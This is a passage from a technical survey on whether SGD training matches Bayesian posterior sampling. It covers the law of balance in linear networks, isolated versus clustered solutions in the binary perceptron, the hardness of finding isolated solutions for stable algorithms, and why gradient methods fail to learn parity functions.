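Ziyin, Li and Ueda also used the law of balance to find the exact long-run distribution of SGD, in the continuous-time approximation, for a deep diagonal linear network. For an input x, the network outputs vx, where v is a sum of products of weights, such as u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ with two layers and a width of two. Balance makes the weights within each surviving product equal in size, which reduces the problem to a distribution over the single number v.

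For two layers and positively correlated x and y, the density near v = 0 behaves like

p(v) ∝ v^(a − 3/2), with a = (S/2η) × E[xy] / Var[xy]

If a is 1/2 or less, the area under this curve near zero is infinite, and the only possible distribution puts all the probability at v = 0. This happens once η/S reaches E[xy]/Var[xy], which is 1/3 for the data in the example. The network then learns nothing, even though moving v away from zero would still lower the loss.

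This happens because, near zero, each batch multiplies the weights by a random factor. If a weight is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, it grows by 5% on average, but one step of each leaves it 10% smaller. With enough noise, almost every run converges to zero.

For the same data, the formula gives four regimes:

| η/S | Long-run distribution of v |
|---|---|
| below 0.11 | one peak away from zero, and zero density at v = 0 |
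| 0.11 to 0.20 | a spike at zero and a second peak |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | only a spike at zero, with some spread |
| above 0.33 | v = 0 in every run |

Even in the first regime, the peak is below the best value, v = 1. It is at 0.985 when η/S is 0.005 and at 0.80 when η/S is 0.1. A posterior with plentiful data concentrates at v = 1, whatever the learning rate. The thresholds between regimes are approximate for real SGD, since correcting for its discrete steps lowers the last one from 1/3 to 1/4.

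Unlike movement along a symmetry, the collapse to zero changes the function. But noise this strong is rare. A learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 100 gives η/S = 0.001, and the collapse would then affect only very weak relationships in the data. If y were 0.001x plus noise of variance 1, the threshold would be about 0.001, so SGD would be on the verge of losing the relationship. With 100 million examples, the posterior would still determine the slope to within about 10%.

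The solution differs from a Gibbs distribution in two more ways. One is what Ziyin, Li and Ueda call fluctuation inversion. Raising η/S makes v fluctuate more in a one-layer model, as a higher temperature would, but in the two-layer model the fluctuations shrink to zero as η/S approaches the threshold. They saw a similar effect in a small tanh network, whose fluctuations vanished before training became unstable.

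The other is a loss of ergodicity. If all the weights start at zero, they stay at zero. The surviving products must all have the same sign, so SGD never settles at u₁w₁ = 1.5 and u₂w₂ = −0.5, although the posterior gives such solutions some probability. In a two-layer network, the ratio between the surviving products also never changes. The same network trained on the same data can therefore have many long-run distributions, depending on its starting weights, but it has only one posterior.

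### Vanishing noise, unlimited time

In the example with two weights, the imbalance after time t is

3.75 × exp(−(η/S) C₀ t)

The imbalance depends on the noise level and time only through their product, so the order of limits matters. If the noise goes to zero first, the imbalance stays at 3.75 however long training runs. If time goes to infinity first, the imbalance falls to zero at any nonzero noise level and stays there as the noise is then removed. SGD with very weak noise therefore can't be treated in the long run as gradient descent with a small correction.

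*Phase Transitions in Attention* makes a similar point about the ball in two wells, where waiting first leads to the posterior. Here, waiting first leads to the posterior only with Langevin noise and the matching weight decay. With gradient noise, it leads to the balanced point, so the kind of noise matters even when the noise is very small.

With η = 0.01 and S = 100, the imbalance shrinks by only four millionths of its value per step, so the reduction that took 5,000 steps in the example takes 1.25 million. This slow decay largely explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, derive quantities like u² − w² that gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves in ReLU networks, attention layers and residual networks. They show that SGD approximately conserves them too, with an error that scales as the square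 of the step size. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call results based on such conservation laws questionable outside the toy setting of an infinitesimal learning rate. In the example, SGD conserves the imbalance to within 10% over 100 steps but removes more than 99% of it over 5,000. SGD therefore approximately conserves the imbalance in short or low-noise runs, but brings the weights close to balance in long, noisy ones.

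### Beyond two weights

Ziyin, Li and Ueda conclude that using SGD to approximate the posterior "may be fundamentally inappropriate when symmetries exist in the model". They suggest that using SGD this way may require removing the symmetries from the loss. They argue formally that SGD's long-run distribution occupies a set of zero volume while the posterior is positive everywhere, which makes the KL divergence between them infinite.

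The problem is less severe in real training runs than the infinity suggests. After a finite number of steps from random starts, the distribution is narrow but still has some width. In the example, the imbalances shrink to about 1/150 of their starting size.

A model with only two weights also exaggerates how widely the posterior spreads. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a Gaussian prior favours layers with equal norms, which reduces the rescaling problem. This preference gets stronger with more weights. For a hidden unit with 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights of the size the prior expects, the posterior ratio of the two squared norms varies by only about 20%. SGD and the posterior can then both be close to balance. Their distributions of this ratio still differ in width, and often in location, because the posterior's typical ratio depends mainly on the prior and SGD's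 on the gradient noise.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show how much the location depends on the data. They extend the law to a broad class of continuous symmetries and prove that, unless the noise vanishes, each symmetry has exactly one balance point for SGD along its flat direction, possibly at infinity. In a two-layer linear network, SGD gives the layers equal norms only if the inputs vary equally in all directions, whereas gradient descent with weight decay always does. The equivalence that Ziyin, Li and Ueda had described between the effect of SGD's noise and weight decay holds for the imbalance between two single weights, but not for whole layers.

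*Neural Thermodynamics* explains the pull towards balance using the η/4 correction to the loss that Huang and Deng give for gradient descent on the full data. For SGD, the correction contains the average squared size of the batch gradient. In the two-weight example, the correction is proportional to u² + w² along the curve uw = 1, so it is smallest at u = w. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove that it breaks every continuous symmetry except those that leave the overall norm of the weights unchanged, such as rotations. With weight decay, each pair of layers in a ReLU network settles at a compromise between equal noise and equal norms.

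Rescaling symmetry, which is also common, barely separates SGD from the posterior. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights before such a layer by the same number often leaves the function unchanged. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) shows, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the norm of these weights follows a deterministic equation. Noise increases the norm and weight decay reduces it until it settles at a fixed value. In the posterior, the norm keeps its prior distribution because the likelihood doesn't depend on it, but for a Gaussian prior over a million weights, the relative spread of that distribution is only 0.07%. Both SGD and the posterior therefore concentrate these weights in a thin shell, although the two shells may have different radii.

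Where SGD stops on the curve also affects Bayesian calculations that start from the trained weights. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) studies a common method that fits a Gaussian around the trained weights and chooses the prior's width by maximising the resulting estimate of the evidence. With plentiful data, the paper's formula for a two-weight ReLU model gives a prior variance of 4.25 at u = 2 and w = 0.5, but 2 at u = w = 1, although both pairs of weights give the same function. The error is in the Gaussian approximation, not the posterior itself. Pal and Rai correct it by moving the network to a standard point on the curve before fitting the Gaussian.

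### When the noise dies out

The law of balance holds only when there is noise. As in Mignacco and Urbani's model, SGD stops once a network fits every example exactly, so the network keeps any remaining imbalance. If the labels in the two-weight example had no noise, so that y = x, the imbalance would stay at its starting value of 3.75. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium* acknowledges this exception but considers it irrelevant to large language models, which train on far more text than they could fit exactly. It is more relevant to small image networks, which often fit all their training data.

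Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that SGD noise matters less than the law of balance might suggest. They tracked how strongly a network had learned each independent component of its target. Without label noise, the gradient noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it and then dies out, leaving the same solution that gradient descent finds. SGD changed how fast the network learned the components but not their order. But their equations assume the weights start out balanced, so they don't test how SGD reaches balance.

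With label noise, they found that the long-run distribution of each component is approximately a Gibbs distribution. The temperature differs between components, which weakens the result's apparent support for the local weight claim. In a two-layer network, by their formula, a component's variance is proportional to its strength, so a component of strength 4 has four times the variance of one of strength 1. With their inputs, which vary equally in all directions, a posterior with plentiful data would give both components the same variance.

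The law for plain SGD also doesn't directly apply to Adam, the optimiser engineers usually use to train language models, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified Adam without batch noise and found that, for a pair of scalar weights, u and w, it conserves |u| − |w| instead of u² − w². For larger linear and attention layers, they found no conserved quantities.

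Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, found something like fluctuation inversion with Adam. They trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols randomised. After 1,000 steps, they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, whereas in a linear model they fluctuated more. This is evidence against treating the learning rate as the temperature of a system that stays in one bowl-shaped region of the loss. It isn't evidence against every thermal account, because a hotter system can also move to a flatter region where it fluctuates less.

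Movement along a symmetry never changes the function, so the law of balance alone can't refute the function claim. The movement can still affect later training, because the valley's walls are steeper in some places than others. In the two-weight example, the curvature across the valley is 8.5 at the starting point and 4 at the balanced point. A learning rate of 0.3 would therefore make SGD leave the valley at the first point but not at the second.

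## Do learning algorithms find typical solutions? The binary perceptron

The law of balance does not settle whether training finds the functions that the posterior favours. Researchers have studied this question in a much simpler model, the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron in which each weight is +1 or −1. They have proved theorems, some as recently as November 2026, about its posterior and the algorithms that train it.

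### One neuron with finitely many settings

The neuron has n weights, written together as σ, so there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Each training example is a list g of n random numbers, usually drawn from a standard Gaussian. There are αn examples, where α is the constraint density. In the one-sided model, a solution is a setting of the weights for which

(g·σ)/√n ≥ κ

holds for every example. Here g·σ is the sum of the products gᵢσᵢ, and the margin κ is a fixed number, often zero. The symmetric model requires |g·σ|/√n ≤ κ instead, with a positive κ, which makes the mathematics easier.

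With κ = 0, the one-sided model describes a neuron learning random labels (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021, *Binary perceptron*). The neuron classifies an input u with label y = ±1 correctly when y(u·σ) is positive. When the label is random, yu has the same distribution as u, so one can set g = yu and drop the labels.

With a uniform prior and error-free labels, each of the Z solutions has posterior probability 1/Z, and every other setting of the weights has probability zero. A posterior sampler is therefore equally likely to return any solution, so it returns typical ones. If 99.99% of solutions have some property, so do 99.99% of its samples.

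In the one-sided model, any two settings of the weights disagree on some inputs, so each setting computes a different function and all functions have the same volume. Mingard and colleagues attributed the match between training and the posterior to a few functions taking up most of the weight space. That explanation can't apply here, so if an algorithm returns typical solutions, it must be for another reason.

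Solutions exist only when there are few enough constraints. For the one-sided model with κ = 0, the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions disappear at a density of about 0.833, and mathematicians proved this more than three decades later. In the symmetric model, the number of solutions is roughly 2ⁿ × P^(αn), where P is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −κ and κ. For 1,000 weights, 500 examples and κ = 1, this gives about 2⁷²⁵ solutions.

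### Why almost every solution is isolated

Krauth and Mézard also predicted that typical solutions lie in very small clusters, far from one another. They used the replica method, a technique from physics for averaging over random systems that often gives correct answers but does not prove them. In 2013 Huang, Wong and Kabashima went further and calculated that a typical solution is completely isolated, so that reaching any other solution requires flipping a number of weights proportional to n. Physicists call such solutions frozen.

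Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, give a simple reason. Every constraint involves every weight, so flipping one weight changes all αn sums. Most sums are too far from the limit for a single flip to push them over it, but about √n are close enough that it can. A neighbouring setting is a solution only if none of these sums crosses the limit.

Suppose we choose 1,000 weights at random and then draw 500 examples that they satisfy, with κ = 0. Flipping one weight has about a 2% chance of violating any given constraint. The chance that all 500 constraints still hold is about 1 in 26,000. Since there are 1,000 weights to flip, an average of 0.04 other solutions differ from this one by a single weight. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples, this average falls to about 10⁻¹⁰.

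Flipping more of the solution's weights gives more settings to try, but each is less likely to work. A setting that differs in k weights is also a solution with probability at most about exp(−c√(nk)), for some constant c. As long as k is a small enough fraction of n, this probability shrinks faster than the number of settings at that distance grows, so there are no other solutions within a distance proportional to n.

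### Algorithms that find solutions anyway

In many other random problems, such as colouring a random graph, solutions break into distant clusters only above some density, and known algorithms tend to fail near that density. In the binary perceptron, typical solutions are isolated at every density. In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, Perkins and Xu (2021) remark that one might therefore guess that finding a solution is hard at every density.

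That guess is wrong. In 2006 Braunstein and Zecchina found solutions with a simple message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly passes estimates between weights and constraints. Other algorithms followed. The table gives the highest density at which each method works in the one-sided model with κ = 0.

| Density α | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Majority votes among the constraints (Kim and Roche, 1998) | Proof |
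| 0.1 | An algorithm from discrepancy theory (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2025) | Proof |
| 0.327 | Fixing the weights one at a time (Jo and Lee, 2026) | Proof |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | Four heuristic algorithms, including message passing | Experiments |
| 0.833 | None, because solutions cease to exist | Proof |

The experimental figures come from *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015). The running time of these four algorithms grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem, while that of simulated annealing grows exponentially. Simulated annealing makes random changes at a temperature that it slowly lowers. Of these methods, it comes closest to sampling from the posterior, because it would end at a uniformly random solution if it stayed in equilibrium all the way down to zero temperature.

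Baldassi and colleagues proposed that the successful algorithms don't find typical solutions. They started from a solution that SBPI, one of the four algorithms, had found using simple local updates for a neuron with 1,001 weights at α = 0.4. They then flipped one weight at a time, moving only between solutions, and travelled a distance proportional to n. This would have been impossible from an isolated solution, because flipping any single weight would have produced a non-solution.

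To describe these solutions they used the local entropy. Let N(σ, d) be the number of solutions that differ from σ in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy is

S(d) = (1/n) log N(σ, d)

If S(d) is positive for all small d above zero, σ has exponentially many solutions close by. An average over all solutions can't detect such regions if they are rare enough, so Baldassi and colleagues weighted each solution by N(σ, d)^y. When y is large, solutions with many others nearby dominate the average even if they are a tiny minority. With this weighting, they found dense clusters at every density below 0.833. Solutions at the core of a cluster are packed almost as closely as they would be without any constraints. Above a density of about 0.77, the local entropy no longer rises steadily with distance, and Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the clusters then break apart and become hard to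 find. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extends the analysis to weights with more than two possible values.

This was also a replica calculation, and high local entropy doesn't by itself make solutions connected. Barbier (2024), in *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, calculates that a solution can have many others at a moderate distance but none next to it, which happens whenever some of its constraints are only just satisfied. Barbier therefore studied chains of solutions in which each differs only slightly from the last. In simulations with α = 0.5, chains could lose their correlation with the starting solution, but at small margins they did so in a complicated way, with solutions far apart in the chain remaining correlated.

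### Proofs of isolation and of a rare cluster

Perkins and Xu proved in 2021 that typical solutions of the symmetric model are isolated at every density where solutions exist. They started from the planted model, where one picks the weights first and then draws examples that they satisfy, as in the calculation with 1,000 weights above. The planted solution is isolated, but this alone doesn't prove the result for the original model, because planting makes data sets with many solutions more likely than they are in that model. Perkins and Xu showed that this distortion is mild in the symmetric model. The number of solutions rarely differs from its average by more than a power of n, so an event that is rare enough under planting is also rare in the original model. The proof relied on an assumption about the shape of one function, which Abbe, Li and Sly verified in another paper the same year.

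Planting doesn't work for the one-sided model, because a few exceptional data sets dominate the average number of solutions, and the typical number is exponentially smaller. Adding up all the examples can even reveal the planting, because the total leans towards the planted weights. Gong and Li found a way around this in October 2026. They proved that for every α > 0 there are positive constants δ and c such that, for large n and with probability at least 1 − exp(−c√n), all but a fraction exp(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within distance δn. The theorem covers both models at every margin.

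Their proof replaces the fixed number of examples with a random number that follows a Poisson distribution. If examples are sorted by the set of weight settings each allows, the numbers of each kind are then independent. Suppose σ is a solution and τ is a setting near it. Any further example that σ satisfies can only remove other solutions, which makes τ less likely to be a solution and 1/Z larger. Because these two quantities move in opposite directions, a standard correlation inequality bounds the average of their product by the product of their averages. Gong and Li therefore don't need to know how much Z varies, the problem that had blocked earlier attempts.

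Abbe and colleagues proved that the rare clusters exist, at least at low density. In the symmetric model, with high probability, there is a cluster in which some solution can be turned into its exact opposite by flipping one weight at a time, with a valid solution at every step. In the one-sided model, for any ε > 0, the cluster contains two solutions that differ in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the weights if the density is low enough.

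They also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to n². For the one-sided model, it works as follows.

1. Set most of the weights arbitrarily.
2. Let all the examples vote on each weight in the next, much smaller block. The weight takes the sign that helps the majority.
3. Pick out the examples that are furthest from being satisfied and let only these vote on the next block.
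4. Repeat with fewer and fewer examples until the weights run out.

The same algorithm helps to prove that the cluster is connected. Changing a single weight from step 1 and running the votes again produces another solution. Abbe and colleagues connect the two solutions with further runs, arranged as a branching tree, until each solution differs from the next by one flipped weight. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) defines rare dense clusters as densely branching trees of solutions, and finds that these trees also explain the limits of a broad class of algorithms whose output varies smoothly with the data.

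### A thousand weights

Suppose a neuron with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ isolated solutions and one cluster of 2⁵⁰ solutions. The posterior probability of the cluster is

2⁵⁰ / (2¹⁰⁰ + 2⁵⁰) ≈ 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

At a billion posterior samples per second, the first sample from the cluster would take about 13 days on average. An algorithm like that of Abbe and colleagues finds a solution in the cluster almost every time. If it does so in 99% of runs, it is about 10¹⁷ times more likely to return any given clustered solution than any given isolated one, while the posterior gives them equal probability.

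A single run that ends in the cluster is therefore overwhelming evidence that the algorithm does not sample from the posterior. For this model and algorithm, the global weight claim fails, and so does the function claim, because different weights compute different functions. Even the qualitative claim fails, because the algorithm reliably finds a kind of solution that has almost no posterior probability. The local weight claim could still hold, since the algorithm might return every solution in the cluster equally often.

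### Can any efficient algorithm find an isolated solution?

Several recent theorems rule out whole classes of algorithms, which makes it less likely that the table just lists the wrong ones. Most of these classes are defined by stability. An algorithm is stable if its output changes little when the data changes slightly.

El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) proved in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* that stable algorithms can't approximately sample the solutions of the symmetric model at any density where solutions exist. Even if we pair the algorithm's outputs with uniformly random solutions as closely as possible, the members of a pair differ, on average, in a constant fraction of their weights.

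In their proof, El Alaoui and Gamarnik take a random solution for one data set and add noise to the data. The noise can have a relative size as small as about (log n)/n. With high probability, the new data set has no solution near the old one, so almost all of the probability in the uniform distribution over solutions moves a long way. A stable algorithm's output distribution barely moves, so it can't be close to the uniform distribution both before and after the change. The argument also rules out certain circuits of logic gates with few layers.

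Failing to sample is not the same as failing to find, however. An algorithm might still pick out some special isolated solutions, even if it can't draw them with equal probability. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, proved two results about this for the one-sided model, at every density and margin:

- A stable algorithm locates an isolated solution with probability at most (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842, plus a term that vanishes as n grows.
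- If a stable algorithm finds some solution with a probability that approaches 1, the probability that it locates an isolated one approaches 0.

A solution is "isolated" here if it has no other solution within any fixed fraction of n, however small. An algorithm locates a solution if its output comes close to that solution. An algorithm is stable if only a vanishing fraction of the weights in its output change when the noise added to the data, as a share of the data's variance, is somewhat larger than (log n)/n.

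The argument for the first result starts by assuming that a stable algorithm usually finds isolated solutions. When the data are perturbed, the algorithm's output stays in the same small ball, so the ball must usually contain an isolated solution for the new data. It is the only solution there, because an isolated solution has no others nearby. But an isolated solution barely satisfies its constraints, so after the perturbation each setting in the ball has at most about an even chance of being a solution. Since the ball usually contains a solution but no single setting is one that often, the ball can be divided into two parts that each have a fair chance of containing a solution.

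All the settings in the ball are nearly the same, so noise that helps one tends to help the others. Finding a solution in one part makes it more likely, not less, that the other part has one too. If S is the probability that the ball contains exactly one solution, Gong and colleagues show that both parts contain a solution with probability at least 2S²/9. Since this can happen only when there isn't exactly one solution,

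2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S

which gives S ≤ 0.842. The second result uses the same correlation in reverse. If the ball often holds just one solution, each part is often empty. Both parts are then sometimes empty together, and the algorithm finds nothing, which contradicts the assumption that it almost always succeeds.

The number 0.842 comes from the method of proof, and the true limit is probably zero. The second result matters more for the Bayesian question because it covers algorithms that almost always succeed. Combined with Gong and Li's theorem, it implies that every such algorithm that is also stable finds atypical solutions in the one-sided model, at any density. This applies to very large n, though, and the explicit bound in the proof is very loose. It allows an algorithm with a failure rate of one in 100 million to return isolated solutions about a quarter of the time. For the symmetric model,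 Gong and colleagues' result covers only solutions that are isolated up to a distance of about √n.

*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, November 2026) removed the constant for a different class of algorithms. An online algorithm fixes the weights one at a time, with access only to the data entries for the current weight and earlier ones. Li and Schoenbach proved that the probability that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution goes to zero at every density and in both models, even with unlimited computing time.

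When only a few weights remain to be chosen, at most one way of choosing them leads to an isolated solution. Their order is arbitrary, so a successful algorithm must choose correctly whichever weight comes next, which in effect means applying one fixed rule to all of them. For an isolated solution, the final sums must also land very close to the limit of some constraint, since otherwise flipping a weight would give another solution. With a fixed rule the sums are nearly Gaussian, so they rarely land that close.

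The word "online" could mislead here, because these algorithms process one weight at a time using all the examples, whereas SGD uses one batch of examples at a time and adjusts every weight repeatedly. Li and Schoenbach's theorem therefore doesn't apply to SGD.

### When a teacher supplies the labels

Random labels follow no rule that could be learned, so these results don't show whether clustered solutions predict better on new examples. To study that, researchers label the examples with a second perceptron, the teacher, whose weights are drawn at random. The learner must find weights that reproduce the teacher's labels.

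Typical solutions are still isolated in this setting. The calculation above shows that the teacher, as a planted solution, is almost always isolated. Given the data, the teacher is a random draw from the posterior, so a posterior sample is almost always isolated too. Baldassi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the replica method, and found that the solutions returned by SBPI again lay in dense regions.

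They also calculated how well each kind of solution predicts new labels. Clustered solutions made fewer mistakes than typical ones, and their calculated error closely matched the error of SBPI with 10,001 weights. But the best predictions came from averaging over all solutions, which is what Bayesian theory recommends.

Geometry explains how a posterior sample can do worse than an algorithm that doesn't use the posterior. Let q be the overlap between two solutions, defined as the average product of their corresponding weights. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Two perceptrons with overlap q disagree on a fraction arccos(q)/π of inputs. Since the teacher is a posterior sample, a typical solution has the same overlap with the teacher as with any other typical solution. If q = 0.5, the typical solution is wrong on a third of new inputs. Averaging over all solutions cancels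 much of their individual differences and raises the overlap with the teacher to √q ≈ 0.71, so the error falls to a quarter. A solution in the middle of a dense cluster is a partial average. Its advantage over a posterior sample is therefore compatible with Bayesian theory, in which the optimal predictor is the average over the posterior.

With enough data, the algorithms and the posterior agree. According to Baldassi and colleagues, the teacher becomes the only solution at a density of 1.245. It is isolated and has all the posterior probability. The heuristic algorithms have trouble between densities of about 1 and 1.5, but above 1.5 they work well again and find the teacher. The theorems about stable algorithms don't apply here, because they assume random labels, and these labels contain information about the teacher.

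### How much carries over to deep networks?

SGD changes weights by small amounts, so it can't train a binary perceptron directly. Continuous weights also change the geometry of the solutions. In a one-sided perceptron whose weights can be any numbers with a fixed total squared size, the solutions form one connected region when κ is zero or positive, so none is isolated. This is because the midpoint of any two solutions also satisfies every constraint, and rescaling it to the right size can't reduce its margin. The argument fails for some models with continuous weights, such as those with a negative margin, and Gong and colleagues list the hardness of finding isolated clusters in these models as an open problem.

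Training can end at atypical solutions even when there are no isolated ones. For example, in Mignacco and Urbani's model, which has continuous weights, SGD ended on the border of the region of perfect solutions.

Baldassi and colleagues trained a network with several layers of binary weights on the MNIST digits, using an extension of one of their simple algorithms. It fitted all the training data, and with about ten million weights it misclassified 1.25% of new images. The solution was again part of a large connected cluster. A random walk through the cluster led to solutions that generalised worse than the starting point. This suggests that the algorithm had found a part of the cluster where solutions generalise well, but the walk could not reach typical solutions, so it doesn't show how they compare.

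The biggest gap is that none of these papers shows that SGD is stable on a real network. Gong and colleagues cite a proof that Kim and Roche's majority algorithm is stable, and they only expect the same of several other perceptron algorithms. With a million weights, their condition would require almost all the final weights to stay nearly the same when one adds noise of somewhat more than 0.4% to every training input and repeats the run with the same random seed. A run would fail this test if many hidden units swapped places, even if the network computed the same function.

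An efficient algorithm also doesn't have to be stable. In a system of parity equations, each equation fixes whether a sum of bits is odd or even. Gong and Li note that Gaussian elimination solves such systems even when their solutions are frozen. It does this by exploiting the algebra of the equations.

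## Can training reach what the posterior prefers?

Gaussian elimination easily solves parity equations, but ordinary networks trained by SGD usually fail to learn the rule behind them, even with more data of the same kind. A set of examples can contain enough information to identify a function even when a given algorithm has no feasible way of finding it. The posterior depends only on that information, so training may never find a function that holds nearly all the posterior probability.

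### A secret subset of bits

Suppose each input is a random string of 100 bits, each written as +1 or −1. Someone picks a secret subset S of the positions (S no longer denotes the batch size), and the label of an input is the product of its bits in S. The learner sees inputs with their labels and must predict the labels of new inputs.

If the learner knows that S has 3 positions, there are 161,700 candidates for S. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 25 examples, an average of 161,699/2²⁵ ≈ 0.005 wrong candidates remain, so the learner can nearly always identify S. A computer can test every candidate almost instantly.

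If S can be any subset, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. About 110 examples still suffice, since the average number of wrong candidates that fit them all is then 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Testing every candidate at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Gaussian elimination avoids this search. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the product becomes a sum, and we only need to track whether it is odd or even. Each example is then a linear equation in 100 unknowns, and solving the equations takes about 100³, or a million, elementary steps.

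A Bayesian who started with equal belief in every subset would be almost certain of S after those 110 examples.

### Stuck in the worse state

Water can stay liquid below its freezing point, even though ice then has the lower free energy. Physicists call such a liquid metastable. The surface of a small ice crystal raises the free energy more than its interior lowers it, so the crystal melts again unless it happens to reach a critical size.

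A network trained on parity can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it starts out guessing, with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 on every example, and that networks computing the right parity make up e⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the prior. After m examples, the free energy is 0.69m for guessing and 500 for the parity solution. The parity solution becomes more probable than guessing under the posterior at about 720 examples, and at 1,000 it is about 10⁸⁴ times as probable. But a guessing network has no gradient to follow at either 100 examples or 1,000.

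The network's landscape is almost flat, with a few narrow holes, whereas the ball in two wells faces a high ridge. Physicists call the network's obstacle an entropic barrier. More noise helps a ball over a ridge, but it doesn't make a hole easier to find. Finding one by drawing networks at random from the prior would take about e⁵⁰⁰ attempts. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, a forum comment from 2024, suggests that practical Monte Carlo samplers would have similar trouble with large networks, because in any realistic time they would move from the starting point to a nearby peak of the likelihood and stay there.

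Some physicists use the posterior to predict how much data a network needs to learn a task. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses it to approximate a network after long stochastic training, and derives how the threshold number of examples scales with the network's width and other settings. The threshold is the amount of data at which the posterior starts to favor the solution that has learned the task. How long training takes to reach that solution can't be worked out from the threshold alone, just as the time water takes to freeze can't be worked out from its freezing point.

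The worse state can even have a training loss of zero. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) generated 13 by 13 grids in which each square was black with probability 1/2, and labelled each grid by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 of these images. It learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A network that memorises the labels and one that computes the parity both fit the training data, so only the prior can make the posterior favour the second.

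### Why the gradient doesn't point to the subset

Let f be the network, y the label, and g = ∂f/∂w the effect of a weight w on the output. For the loss ½(f − y)², the average gradient with respect to w is

E[f g] − E[y g]

Only E[y g], the correlation between g and the secret parity, depends on the secret. Different parities are uncorrelated, and the squares of g's correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ of them add up to the average of g². If this average is 1, a typical correlation is about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵.

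Adding weights doesn't help much. Suppose the computer ignores any correlation below 10⁻⁶. At each training step, one weight can then have a noticeable correlation with at most 10¹² subsets, and a million weights with at most 10¹⁸. Over a million steps the total is at most 10²⁴, which is fewer than one subset in a million. If the secret is any of the other subsets, the run follows the same path and ends at the same network, whichever subset it is.

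The same calculation gives the number of examples required for an informative gradient. Averaging over B examples leaves a random error of about 1/√B. With 3 secret bits out of 100, a typical correlation is at most 1/√161,700 ≈ 0.0025, so the signal is as large as the error only at about 161,700 examples. The number of examples needed to detect S in a typical gradient grows with the number of candidates, while the number needed to identify S grows only with the logarithm of that number.

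In 1998, Michael Kearns generalized this argument, proving that any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn some parities. Such an algorithm works from averages instead of individual examples. Each query returns the average of some function of the input and label, correct to within a tolerance. A gradient averaged over all inputs is one such average. For parities of k secret bits out of d, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound on the number of queries that grows like dᵏ when the tolerance is constant, though about k log d examples contain enough information to identify the bits.

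*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes two weaknesses of the theorem. The theorem allows the errors in the answers to be adversarial, while the errors in real gradients are random. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so it can't explain why networks fail on a particular one, such as the product of all the bits.

Shoshani and Shamir therefore proved a result for every fixed parity that is large enough. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, which is Langevin dynamics in discrete steps. For a randomly initialised unit and a secret of 100 bits, their bound puts the typical correlation below 10⁻⁵. With gradients this small, the weights essentially wander at random, and the number of steps needed for real progress grows exponentially with the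 number of secret bits.

The theorem's constants are loose. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only to secrets of more than about 2,000 bits, although networks fail in practice on far smaller ones. It also uses a linear loss with no lower limit, so Langevin dynamics has no Gibbs distribution to converge to. But it shows that noise with the same strength in every direction doesn't make up for a missing slope, so this obstacle would remain even if SGD's noise were exactly like thermal noise.

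### Does the network's prior favour parity?

Parity distinguishes SGD from posterior sampling only if a neural network's posterior favours the correct parity function, which arguments about parity often fail to establish. The Bayesian who needed 110 examples had a prior over parity functions alone, whereas a network's prior also covers all the functions that memorise the training labels and behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

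Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, supply the missing step for one kind of posterior. They draw random weights until a network fits every training example, which is how Mingard and colleagues defined their posterior. Let p be the prior probability of drawing a network that computes the true function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampled network has an error below ε once the number of examples exceeds

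(−log p + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

The sampler needs about 1/p draws to find the true function, so it is choosing among about 1/p networks. A number of examples proportional to log(1/p) is enough to rule out the bad ones.

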